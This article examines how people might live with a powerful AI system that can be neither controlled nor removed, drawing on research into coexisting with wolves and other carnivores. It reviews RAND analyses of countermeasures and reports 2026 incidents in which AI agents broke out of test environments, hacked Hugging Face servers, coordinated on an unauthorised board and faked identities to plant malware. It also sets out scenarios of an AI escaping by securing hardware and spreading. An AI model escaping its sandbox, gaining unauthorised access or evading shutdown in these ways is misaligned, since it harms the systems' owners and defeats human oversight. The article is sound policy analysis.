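# Coexistence regimes for powerful AI systems that cannot be fully controlled or removed

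## What it means to coexist with something that is neither controlled nor removed

A coexistence regime is the set of rules, bodies and practices that keep harm within stated limits while a dangerous party that people cannot fully control remains present. Conservation scientists study such regimes for wolves, bears, lions and other large carnivores that live where people farm and herd. People could one day need a similar regime for a powerful rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. If they could neither redirect nor eliminate it, they would have to limit the damage while it kept running.

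Little of the literature on AI safety deals with systems that can be neither controlled nor removed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds that it concentrates almost exclusively on prevention and on alignment, the degree to which an AI system acts for what people want or need. Nobody knows how likely we are to face such a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that today's systems use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely, though their argument is theoretical and they give no probability.

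### Control and removal

Control of an AI system is the ability to direct, correct or stop it reliably. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models names nearly the same three abilities, and it is possible to have one without another. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Its user could not direct it, yet regaining control afterwards was simple. Under the European wording, that arguably counts as a loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control much more narrowly, requiring that the systems be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

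Control also has a wider sense, on which a coexistence regime depends. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people might keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. They might also lose that control because of an AI that gains none itself, for example if fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

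A sheep farmer in wolf country illustrates the wider sense of control. For Chin and colleagues, control requires a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, with enough capacity to cope with whatever interferes. The farmer counts carcasses, decides that the losses are too high and builds a fence. If the fence is good enough for the number of wolves nearby, the farmer is in control of the flock without directing the wolves.

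Removal means eliminating every working copy of an AI system, or every animal of a population in an area. Emergency planners often settle for less than this strict standard. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, a contained system may survive as long as it cannot operate freely, and responders then try to eliminate it before they lift the restrictions that contain it. The one surefire alternative he names is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely, for instance by restoring electric power while keeping networks disconnected. That would already be a coexistence regime, though a ruinous one.

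### Three situations, and the ground between them

While a system is under control, its developer can correct it or switch it off, and ordinary engineering and product law can deal with the harm it does. If control has failed but removal would still work, the result is what Gruetzemacher calls an "extremely costly" incident. He proposes containment plans for these incidents, ranging from isolating a single system to shutting down power grids.

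Control and removal may both fail. Gruetzemacher holds that an "impossible" scenario implicitly needs no response plan, and that effort should go into preventing it by making infrastructure hard enough to attack. He also concedes that such scenarios would not always end in extinction or catastrophe, though he expects them to be bad and permanent. If outcomes after a failed removal vary in severity, what people do afterwards matters, and someone should think about it in advance.

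The differences between these situations are matters of degree, as open-weight models show. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor usage, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, but according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

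Developers can no longer stop a model once they have released its weights, but they can still partly monitor it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes indirect ways to do this. Developers can monitor modified versions that others host publicly, and they can infer likely misuse from the abuse they see on comparable models of their own. They can also embed a fingerprint that lets them trace a modified version back to its source, although such signals are harder to sustain after the weights are released.

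The person running a downloaded copy of a model can usually turn it off, so the copy is not outside everyone's control. Chin and colleagues insist on always asking who is in control and at what level, and for a released model the answers differ for the developer, the user and the state. A released model is therefore not a rogue AI. But release makes it harder to remove, without any change in the model itself, because there is no longer a short, known list of copies.

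### Residual risk and bounded harm

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen measures are in place. Suppose that wolves take 20 sheep a year from a flock of 400, and that a fence reduces the loss to 8. The residual risk is 8 sheep a year, and the relative risk, the rate of loss with the fence divided by the rate without it, is 0.4. Since every imperfect measure leaves some residual risk, a regime should be judged by whether anyone has set a limit on that risk, not by whether any remains.

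Bounded harm is harm with a stated limit on both the usual yearly loss and the worst single loss. Wolves cannot kill more sheep than a farmer owns, so the size of the flock sets the second limit. Harm from AI has no such natural limit, and the worst single loss can be far larger than the usual yearly loss.

Some invented figures show how far. Let AI systems cause 200 small incidents a year at $1 million each, and let there also be one chance in 500 each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected yearly loss is then

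200 × $1 million + (1/500) × $1 trillion = $0.2 billion + $2 billion = $2.2 billion.

A measure that halves the small incidents saves $0.1 billion, under 5 percent of the total. It would still look excellent in the published statistics, because recorded incidents would fall by half and there is about a 98 percent chance (0.998^10) that a decade of records would contain no disaster.

Published scenarios lie mostly at the far end of this range. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for the damage to be estimated in dollars. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and 4 of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Researchers wrote these scenarios, so they don't show how often such events happen. The dollar estimates are also rough. The study's chart plots severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to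 interrupt) on separate axes, but both values come from the same dollar estimate.

Their category of "bounded" loss of control is easily confused with bounded harm. It covers events that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps with heavy losses, whether or not anyone stated a ceiling in advance. A coexistence regime that promises bounded harm must name both figures beforehand and then keep to them.

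### Why carnivores

Carnivores are a useful comparison because they roam, learn, cause real losses and cannot take instructions. A rogue AI system can take instructions but does not reliably follow them. People also live with carnivores on a large scale. The ecologists Guillaume Chapron and José Vicente López-Bao estimate that more than 40,000 bears, lynx and wolves live in Europe, which has about 100 inhabitants per square kilometre and few if any areas free of human activity. Farmers and governments there and elsewhere have tried fences, guard dogs, culls and payments, and researchers have counted the results, but no comparable evidence exists for rogue AI.

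One weakness of the comparison is that wolves are present because societies decided to keep them, while a rogue AI would be present because nobody could get rid of it. Critics of coexistence rightly stress this difference in power. People came close to eradicating large carnivores from parts of the United States and Europe, and the animals returned after public attitudes and policy changed.

Writers on AI already use predators as images, mostly to warn. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CBS News in April 2025 that humanity is like someone with a "really cute tiger cub" who should worry unless they are quite sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Fortune (2025) repeated the image that August, along with his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with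 a story about sparrows who decide to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant, and he does not say how the story ends.

The cub in Hinton's remark is still small and the owl in Bostrom's fable is still an egg or a chick, so both images are about whether to bring the animal home at all. Neither deals with the sparrows' position once a grown owl is loose in the wood, which is roughly where the research on carnivores begins.

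Nobody seems to have applied that research to institutions for AI. The nearest work, *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), derives design principles from mutualism, a relation from which both sides gain. But the AI systems it describes learn only within defined governance limits and prefer actions that people can pause or roll back, so they belong to the first of the three situations.

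Any lesson drawn from wolves for AI is an argument by analogy. Evidence from wolf management can show what a type of institution depends on. For example, if payments to herders break down wherever inspectors cannot tell which animal made the kill, then a payment scheme for AI damage that needs the same kind of attribution has a weak point. But a trial showing that fences protect sheep cannot be used to estimate how well a barrier would hold against an AI system.

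### A definition from conservation

Carter and Linnell (2016) give the most useful definition of coexistence for this purpose in *Co-Adaptation Is Key to Coexisting with Large Carnivores*. They describe a "dynamic but sustainable state" in which people and large carnivores adapt to each other while using the same land. Effective institutions govern how people deal with the animals and must secure three results: the long-term persistence of the carnivore population, social legitimacy, and tolerable levels of risk. Carter and Linnell base the definition on their experience in conservation and offer it as a benchmark that may be hard to reach. In *Coexistence beyond disciplinary silos* (2025), Krauss, Fiasco and colleagues adopted the definition for a project on jaguars, wolves, lions and brown bears in four countries, while noting that researchers do not always define the word explicitly.

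People and carnivores adapt mainly by learning from experience, each pursuing their own interests. In the forests of Chitwan National Park in Nepal and the surrounding area, tigers share ground with large numbers of people who come to gather resources, but the people are most active by day and the tigers by night. Herders elsewhere hang lights over corrals, or send adults out with the livestock instead of children.

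AI systems also adapt, so this part of the definition describes them too, but it is much less reassuring in their case. A tiger that avoids people can still find deer, whereas a rogue AI seeking computing power or money would be after things that people control, and whatever it learned about a barrier might help it get through. Even in animals, adaptation can help or hinder coexistence. Carter and Linnell warn that carnivores' ability to live in human landscapes can make harmful encounters more likely.

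The part about institutions carries over best to AI. Carter and Linnell define institutions as the formal and informal rules that govern human behaviour. A grazing permit works if the herder complies with it, even though wolves do not. Rules for AI could similarly bind data-centre operators, insurers and power plant owners, whether or not the AI system itself complied.

Persistence is a goal in conservation, but it should not be one in a coexistence regime for rogue AI. Some conservation researchers treat it as the whole goal. Chapron and López-Bao, writing in the same journal issue as Carter and Linnell, define coexistence simply as "the lasting persistence of self-sustaining large carnivore populations in human-dominated landscapes". The persistence of a rogue AI is unwelcome, and the regime should end as soon as the AI can be removed without unacceptable harm.

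In the carnivore studies, evidence about dead livestock and injured people is therefore more relevant to AI systems than evidence about how many animals survived. A programme that saves wolves by persuading farmers to put up with the same losses is a success for conservation, but it offers almost no lessons for coexisting with AI.

Legitimacy matters in both conservation and AI regimes, but the typical rule-breaker differs. Carter and Linnell cite a Swedish study which found that illegal killing accounted for about half of all wolf deaths, and they report that researchers blame much of the illegal killing in Scandinavia on conflict between interest groups and distrust of the authorities. Poachers defeat a conservation regime by removing the animal, whereas the greater threat to an AI regime would be people who kept the dangerous system running, for example by renting it servers or hiding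 a copy. Their resentment could well have the same source. International bodies may favour more carnivores while nearby villages carry the risk, and people who had to live with an AI system's damage under rules made elsewhere would have a similar complaint.

The idea of tolerable risk also applies to AI, but an AI regime needs a separate limit on the worst loss. Tolerance among people who live near carnivores often has little to do with measured losses. In some areas, for example, Tibetan Buddhist monasteries protect snow leopards that kill livestock, because the animals have religious value. Conservationists can welcome this tolerance, but for AI it is a reason for caution, because people may get used to a system before it does its worst harm. A regulator can learn something about the usual loss from people's tolerance, but very little about the worst one.

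### Questions for every measure

Protection, penalties, payments, trade and oversight work in different ways, and a measure may succeed with wolves for reasons that don't apply to AI. Four questions help determine whether the reasons for a measure's success also apply to AI.

1. Whose behaviour does the measure change? It may be the dangerous party's, or only that of the people around it. Packer, in *Risk reduction, rangeland use, and the future of human–carnivore coexistence*, reasons from economic theory that better protection against predators may also alter how herders manage their livestock, with more grazing pressure as one result.

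2. What does it need in order to work? A fence needs upkeep. A penalty needs someone who can identify the offender, and an offender that can feel the loss or learn from it.

3. How does it fail? Some measures wear out slowly and in plain view, others all at once. Packer's herders illustrate a third way, moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss or because a fallback exists. Companies behind a strong digital barrier might likewise connect machinery that they would otherwise have kept offline.

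4. Does it limit the worst loss or only the usual one? Years of good figures on small incidents cannot settle this, as the invented example of the trillion-dollar disaster shows. The answer has to come from the way the measure works, and in particular from whether anything would still cap the damage on the day the measure failed.

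## Why removing a widespread AI system could fail

If people could remove a rogue AI without unacceptable losses, they would have little reason to plan for living with it. Whether they could depends largely on how many copies exist and where they run. Vox noted that current models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres. A system trying to avoid shutdown could also copy itself to any other servers it could reach.

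In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, the American research organisation that published the paper, examines what the United States could do at that point. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He looks for responses with global reach that the United States could carry out quickly and alone, and assesses three: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear detonations in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent against the rogue system. He told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

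### Nuclear pulses from space

The pulses are meant to destroy or disable the electronics that run the AI. A nuclear warhead detonated in space sends an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, and the first, very fast part of the pulse induces high voltages in conductors. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can ruin small components. Using larger warheads strengthens the field little, because it levels off near that peak.

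A single burst covers less ground than one might expect. Vermeer estimates that it can touch more than a million square kilometres, but that the field exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 of them. The contiguous United States covers roughly 8 million square kilometres, so blanketing it at high strength would take about

8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80 detonations,

which is within his range of 50 to 100. For a tenth of the Earth's land, which totals about 150 million square kilometres, the figure is

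0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

The bursts could not all go off at once, because each pulse depends on the state of the upper atmosphere, which needs time to recover from the previous burst. Nobody knows how long that recovery takes. A system spread over many countries might use the intervals to move.

Vermeer would consider an attack with nuclear electromagnetic pulses viable only if four assumptions held. One is that the pulses would break their targets. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may offer similar shielding, but only a real detonation would show whether the pulses work. Another is that the country has enough suitable warheads and ways to deliver them, which is plausible for a list of data centres but much less so for whole continents.

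His third assumption is that the attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people. The pulses could wreck power grids, and if the AI came back from backups, people would lack the electricity, computers and telephones they needed to respond. The fourth is that other nuclear powers do not retaliate. Without prior agreement, they would see what looked exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions hold. He adds that cutting power to the targets, where they are known, would probably work better and do less damage.

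### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself further and to keep existing copies from coordinating, but it would not delete those copies. Vermeer considers three places to intervene.

One way to shut down the internet would be to halt its routing system, through which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. To do this, the United States would need to control nearly all the largest backbone providers at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad.

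Shutting down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might not stop a capable AI. Domain names exist mainly for people's convenience, and the AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The system looks relatively easy to shut down, because 12 organisations operate its 13 root servers and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. But many networks keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.

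The internet's physical network includes more than 1,000 exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. But private links and satellites would remain, and he considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole network in any useful time.

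A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety, military operations and the control systems of power and water plants. He concludes that interfering with routing or domain names may be feasible for a while, but would contain the AI only if the AI could not find its own ways to communicate, an assumption he finds unrealistic for a highly capable system. People would still have to track down every copy and organise the search without the internet.

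### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI for use against a rogue system. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

Both the vermin and the hunter would need the ability to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer assumes this is possible, since the rogue AI would presumably have that ability already. He is less sure that either could win. Vermin would have to modify themselves faster than the rogue AI could adapt, and a hunter would have to defeat an unconstrained opponent while staying under human control. The hunter may be unable to do both, because any guardrail that keeps it obedient could also slow it down. However, it could have whole data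 centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to find capacity on hijacked machines.

These tools would do less damage to infrastructure than the other two options, and Vermeer rates them as more likely to work. They are also highly speculative, and their main side effect could be a second loss of control. He would like vermin to contain a kill switch but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without a kill switch, vermin that defeated the rogue AI could leave people with a new population of self-copying programs that they could not remove.

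Vermeer also discusses combining the three, with hunters first, an internet shutdown next and nuclear pulses as the last resort. The order matters because each step damages what the previous one relied on. Hunters need working networks to reach their targets, and they can't use data centres that have lost power.

### What the analysis does and does not rule out

Vermeer's paper is one analyst's reasoning from published technical work, and he calls it preliminary. He leaves out local measures, such as isolating parts of a network or cutting power to individual data centres, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade an AI, though he expects both to be critical parts of an overall strategy. He also notes that governments that had planned together before a crisis would have better options than a single country improvising during one. He has shown that three drastic tools are unreliable, but this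 is far from showing that removal is impossible.

He considers only an AI so dangerous that massive collateral damage might be worth accepting, but removal could also fail because an AI does too little harm to justify drastic methods. If a rogue AI cost the world a few billion dollars a year, no government would detonate nuclear weapons or switch off the internet to get rid of it, even if either method were certain to work. Systems that do this moderate level of harm may be the ones people are most likely to end up living with.

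### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A government would have to work out what was attacking it before it could choose among these options. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency that tested this. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours and recommended a response to the president. RAND ran the exercise four times from spring 2025 onwards with 50 people in all, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

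The exercise has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks have occurred around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide, and are taking over factories. (An agent is an AI system that performs tasks by taking actions itself.) The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

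Participants needed to know who was responsible because the best responses to different culprits conflicted. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further, which would be difficult if they were also mobilising against it. The participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

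In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, since private companies own most of them and some come from abroad. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate anything.

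Many participants concluded that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about real events, because the designers had written the AI's worldwide spread into the story. The finding about attribution is stronger, because it came up in all four runs and rests on a conflict between policies that would exist however capable the AI was. Attribution also matters for removal, since a government that wrongly blamed a rival state would lose time and cooperation while the AI's copies multiplied.

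### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given its models a hacking challenge before release. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. The lawyer Valeska Bloch (2026) explained that the agents were looking for information that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face's security team eventually detected and stopped the intrusion.

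The attack was much larger than it first appeared. About 700 agents took part over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). These figures come from METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week in July.

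More cases followed in August. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reported disclosures by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute that one agent had faked identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website. Outside the laboratories, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the result the country's first known autonomous AI hack.

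*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes several types of activity that people often confuse. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment an agent is supposed to work in. Both have happened, and the Hugging Face attack involved both. Sourbut wrote in October that full escape remained hypothetical.

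If an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks another company, its developer can still switch it off as long as the model behind it runs on the developer's machines. The developer could lose that ability if the system escaped fully. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, has described how this could happen. In his scenario, a system arranges to run on hardware its developer does not control, either by paying for it or by using it without the owner's knowledge, and then spreads by hacking more machines or finding money.

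No full escape was publicly known in early December 2026. At the end of November, Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines into four groups in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* and found no full escape among them. In three groups the weak point was in ordinary computing infrastructure, and the fourth was a controlled study. This is only partly reassuring, because a system running unnoticed on somebody else's hardware would not make the headlines.

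### Amodei's warning and the dispute over "rogue"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months. He pointed to the Hugging Face attack and said that a network of AI bots could cause billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without guardrails. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes his warning, replies from several sceptics and Aguirre's scenario. Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

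Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replied that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", that they communicated because training had rewarded them for it, and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face hack an example of negligence. A commentary in Fortune (2026) added that talk of models "going rogue" is convenient for the companies, because people who believe the agents act on their own will pay less attention to those responsible for them.

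The sceptics have a good case about blame. During a test at Anthropic, developers told models that the models had no internet access when they did. Furze, in *Rogue AI*, thinks the models reasonably treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. The people who set up a test are responsible for a mistake like that.

But the word "rogue" need not imply a motive. Vermeer's definition depends on what a system does, not why, so an agent that pursues an assigned goal by forbidden means can meet it. The OECD also looks at effects when it classifies events. Its *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) classified the cases as "incidents" because they involved unauthorised access and attempted harm, even where defenders had contained the attack. A system without a hostile motive is no easier to remove. If an obedient but badly instructed system spread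 to thousands of machines, people would have to search for copies just as they would with a hostile one.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely anytime soon, because the most capable models need massive data centres and very few places in the world could host them. This matters for removal because, if he is right, an escaped model could run in only a few places, and people could watch them all. He also said the fears would seem more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems.

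Some evidence of that kind may now exist. Rogue AI Agent Tracker, an anonymous website and therefore a weak source, describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. An AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, reportedly spread through a closed test network of 33 machines and ran its reasoning on the graphics processors it captured. Even if accurate, the account does not refute Thickstun's point about the largest models, but it does suggest that smaller systems could spread on much more common hardware.

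### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, removing every copy is practically impossible, even if the model could not have escaped on its own.

A widespread AI system is harder to recall than a faulty car, which is a single object with a serial number and a registered owner. The system's weights are a computer file. Every copy works as well as the original, and deleting the original leaves the others untouched. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy. It could build in an expiry date, but whoever holds the file also controls the software that runs it and can remove the check. Courts can order websites to stop offering a model, but these orders do not reach private disks or people in countries that ignore them. Searching for exact copies will not find them all, because compressing or further training a model changes the file.

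A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so its size does little to prevent copying. Running the model is much harder because the computer has to hold that terabyte in fast memory, which would take at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Suppose that people have downloaded 10,000 copies of an AI system's weights and that a worldwide campaign deletes 99.9 percent of them. Someone could make 10,000 copies again from any one of the remaining ten, as fast as a network can carry them. Weights that thieves have stolen, or that an AI system has copied out by itself, would be equally hard to recall.

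A stored copy does no harm until someone or something runs it. Running the largest models takes expensive equipment that uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. Authorities who could not find every copy might still find most of the places able to run one. They would have to keep watching those places for as long as a copy might survive, and there would be more places to watch as ordinary computers became able to run the same model.

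## Protecting what could be harmed: barriers, guarding and separation

If some copies of a dangerous AI system are bound to survive, people can still protect the things it might damage. Livestock owners have guarded their animals against carnivores for thousands of years, yet there is surprisingly little evidence about which protections work.

Eklund, López-Bao and colleagues (2017), in *Limited evidence on the effectiveness of interventions to reduce livestock predation*, looked for studies that compared protected livestock with a control group. Their search returned 27,781 publications. They read 562 in full, and 21 of those (3.7 percent) qualified. These studies covered only 10 of the 30 carnivore species on their list, and none tested ordinary electric fences, although experts widely recommend them.

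A year later, *Carnivore conservation needs evidence-based livestock protection* (van Eeden, Eklund and colleagues, 2018) compared that review with three others. Together, the four reviews included 114 studies from more than 40 years of research. Too few studies compared a measure with a proper control, or with another measure, to support strong conclusions. The reviews do agree that guardian animals, livestock enclosures and fladry (a line hung with strips of cloth) have worked in several well-designed tests.

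Van Eeden and colleagues rate a study as gold standard if researchers randomly choose which herds to protect and avoid bias in measuring the results. A silver-standard study follows herds before and after protection, without random assignment. The weakest studies compare herds whose owners chose whether to protect them. Owners often put up a fence because wolves have just attacked, so the fenced farms may be the ones in the worst places, which can hide a fence's benefit. Losses also usually fall after an exceptionally bad year, whether or not anyone builds anything, so a fence that does nothing can appear to work.

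Eklund and colleagues express their results as relative risks. If carnivores kill 2 of every 100 protected animals and 10 of every 100 unprotected ones, the relative risk is

(2/100) ÷ (10/100) = 0.2,

which is an 80 percent reduction in losses. A figure above 1 means that the protected animals fared worse. The ratio does not show how much evidence lies behind it. In two flocks of equal size, one dead sheep against five gives 0.2, just as 100 against 500 does, but a single extra death in the protected flock would double the first figure to 0.4.

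### What fences, herders and dogs achieved

These are some of the relative risks that Eklund and colleagues calculated. Each row comes from a single study.

| Protection | Carnivores | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Night barns for sheep, Slovenia | Bears; wolves | 0.04; 0.25 |
| Night corrals, southern Brazil | Pumas | 0.25 |
| Fortified enclosures | Lions | 0.12 |
| Enclosures made of poles instead of bush | Spotted hyenas; leopards | 0.26; 3.50 |
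| Herders with the sheep | Coyotes, pumas and black bears | 0.49 |
| Guard dogs on open pasture | Coyotes | 0.08 for lambs; 0.27 for ewes |
| Flagged lines | Wolves | 0 |
| More scarecrows on an enclosure | Lions, leopards and hyenas | 1.18 |

Replacing bush with poles in livestock enclosures cut the risk from hyenas to about a quarter but multiplied the risk from leopards by three and a half. Some carnivores climb and others dig or jump, so a wall that stops one may not stop another. Eklund and colleagues add that a badly chosen enclosure can increase losses, probably because the livestock cannot escape once a predator is inside. A barrier could therefore reduce typical losses while making the worst attacks more damaging.

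*Patterns of livestock depredation and cost-effectiveness of fortified livestock enclosures* (Kissui, Kiffner and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the larger field tests, which followed 45 chain-link enclosures in northern Tanzania from 2009 to 2013 and paired each with a nearby traditional thorn-bush enclosure. Over 1,152 monthly visits, the researchers recorded 0.081 raid attempts a month at the chain-link enclosures and 0.102 at the traditional ones, a difference of one attempt per household in about four years.

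Hyenas made 89 percent of the attacks. The odds of a successful hyena raid were 21 percent lower at fortified enclosures, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 percent lower to 50 percent higher, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. Kissui and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fortification works and that an average enclosure pays for itself in two to three years. That estimate multiplies the average difference in losses by market prices, so it is no more reliable than the difference itself. By their own figures, the largest enclosures take 19 years to pay for themselves.

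Fortified enclosures had a relative risk of 0.12 in the lion study. The contrast shows that a result for one predator in one place may reveal little about other predators or places. Farmers at least know which carnivores live nearby, but the operator of a power station may not know what an AI system can do until the system does it.

Herders and dogs protect livestock partly by noticing attacks and starting a response. One study of lions, leopards and hyenas found fewer attacks where there were more dogs (0.59). These dogs were not guarding breeds and probably helped by alerting people, which is useful only if someone can arrive in time.

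A review of research on big cats seems at first to contradict the good results for dogs. Krafte Holland, Larson and Powell (2018), in *Characterizing conflict between humans and big cats Panthera spp*, covered 186 articles on tigers, lions, jaguars, leopards and snow leopards. Only 39 of them evaluated any measure. For each measure, the reviewers calculated

success ratio = articles that evaluate and recommend it ÷ articles that evaluate it.

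Livestock husbandry (better ways of keeping and moving the animals) scored 10/14 (0.71), fences 3/6 (0.50) and dogs 1/7 (0.14).

These ratios count recommendations and do not measure how many animals a method saved. A study that found dogs halved the losses but did not recommend them because they cost too much to feed would lower the score for dogs, and one that recommended fences after finding a tiny benefit would raise the score for fences. Krafte Holland and colleagues describe dogs as effective against several kinds of cat, but name the cost of buying, feeding and training them as the obstacle.

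### Randomised trials of lights

Lights are cheap and easy to move, which suits nomadic herders. Franchini, Gavette and colleagues (2026), in *Livestock Depredations and Prevention Strategies to Foster Human-Carnivore Coexistence*, tested them in western Mongolia, where wolves and snow leopards kill livestock. They picked 20 herders at random to receive a Foxlight, a solar-powered lamp that flashes in different colours all night, and 18 to go without. Over the next year, wolves attacked sheep and goats at night at 2 of the 20 sites with lights, killing 11 animals, and at 3 of the 18 sites without them, killing 31.

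Per site, the herders with lights lost about a third as many animals:

(11/20) ÷ (31/18) = 0.32.

The abstract gives the reduction as approximately 30 percent, but these counts imply 68 percent.

Neither figure is very reliable, because there were only five attacks, all in one of the two localities. Wolves there attacked 2 of 8 lit sites (25 percent) and 3 of 10 unlit ones (30 percent). In the other locality, which had 12 of the 20 lights, no herder lost a sheep or goat at night, with or without a light. According to the household records, each of the five herders lost exactly as many animals as in the year before the trial (6, 11, 16, 5 and 4), which may be a copying error.

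The trial does show why control groups matter. Night losses among the herders without lights fell from 66 animals to 31, so a before-and-after study of lit sites alone would have overstated the lights' effect. The trial also shows the limits of a measure that works only at night, since 122 of the 127 wolf attacks on all livestock in the two localities that year came by day.

*Gold-standard experiments to deter predators from attacking farm animals* (Treves, Fergus and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of trials with a stronger design. Each herd spends half the study with protection and half without, in random order, so researchers can compare the herd with itself. In the first such trial on working farm animals, with 11 herds of llamas and alpacas high in the Chilean Andes, lights deterred pumas. A second Chilean trial, unpublished at the time, suggested that lights did not. The first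 site was very remote, and Treves and colleagues think its pumas may never have got used to artificial light.

In another of their trials, involving 32 herds in Colombia, the owners tended to be more tolerant of carnivores afterwards and to think better of deterrents, despite little or no evidence that the lights had protected their animals. People's confidence in a barrier meant to protect them is therefore poor evidence that it works.

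### How quickly deterrents wear off

Animals learn to ignore a repeated signal that never leads to anything. This habituation limits how long a deterrent is useful. Khorozyan and Waltert (2019), in *How long do anti-predator interventions remain effective?*, found only 26 cases in which anyone had tracked the effect of a non-invasive measure over time. In their classification, protection may fall almost at once, hold for a while and then fall, or stay high throughout, depending on how fast habituation sets in.

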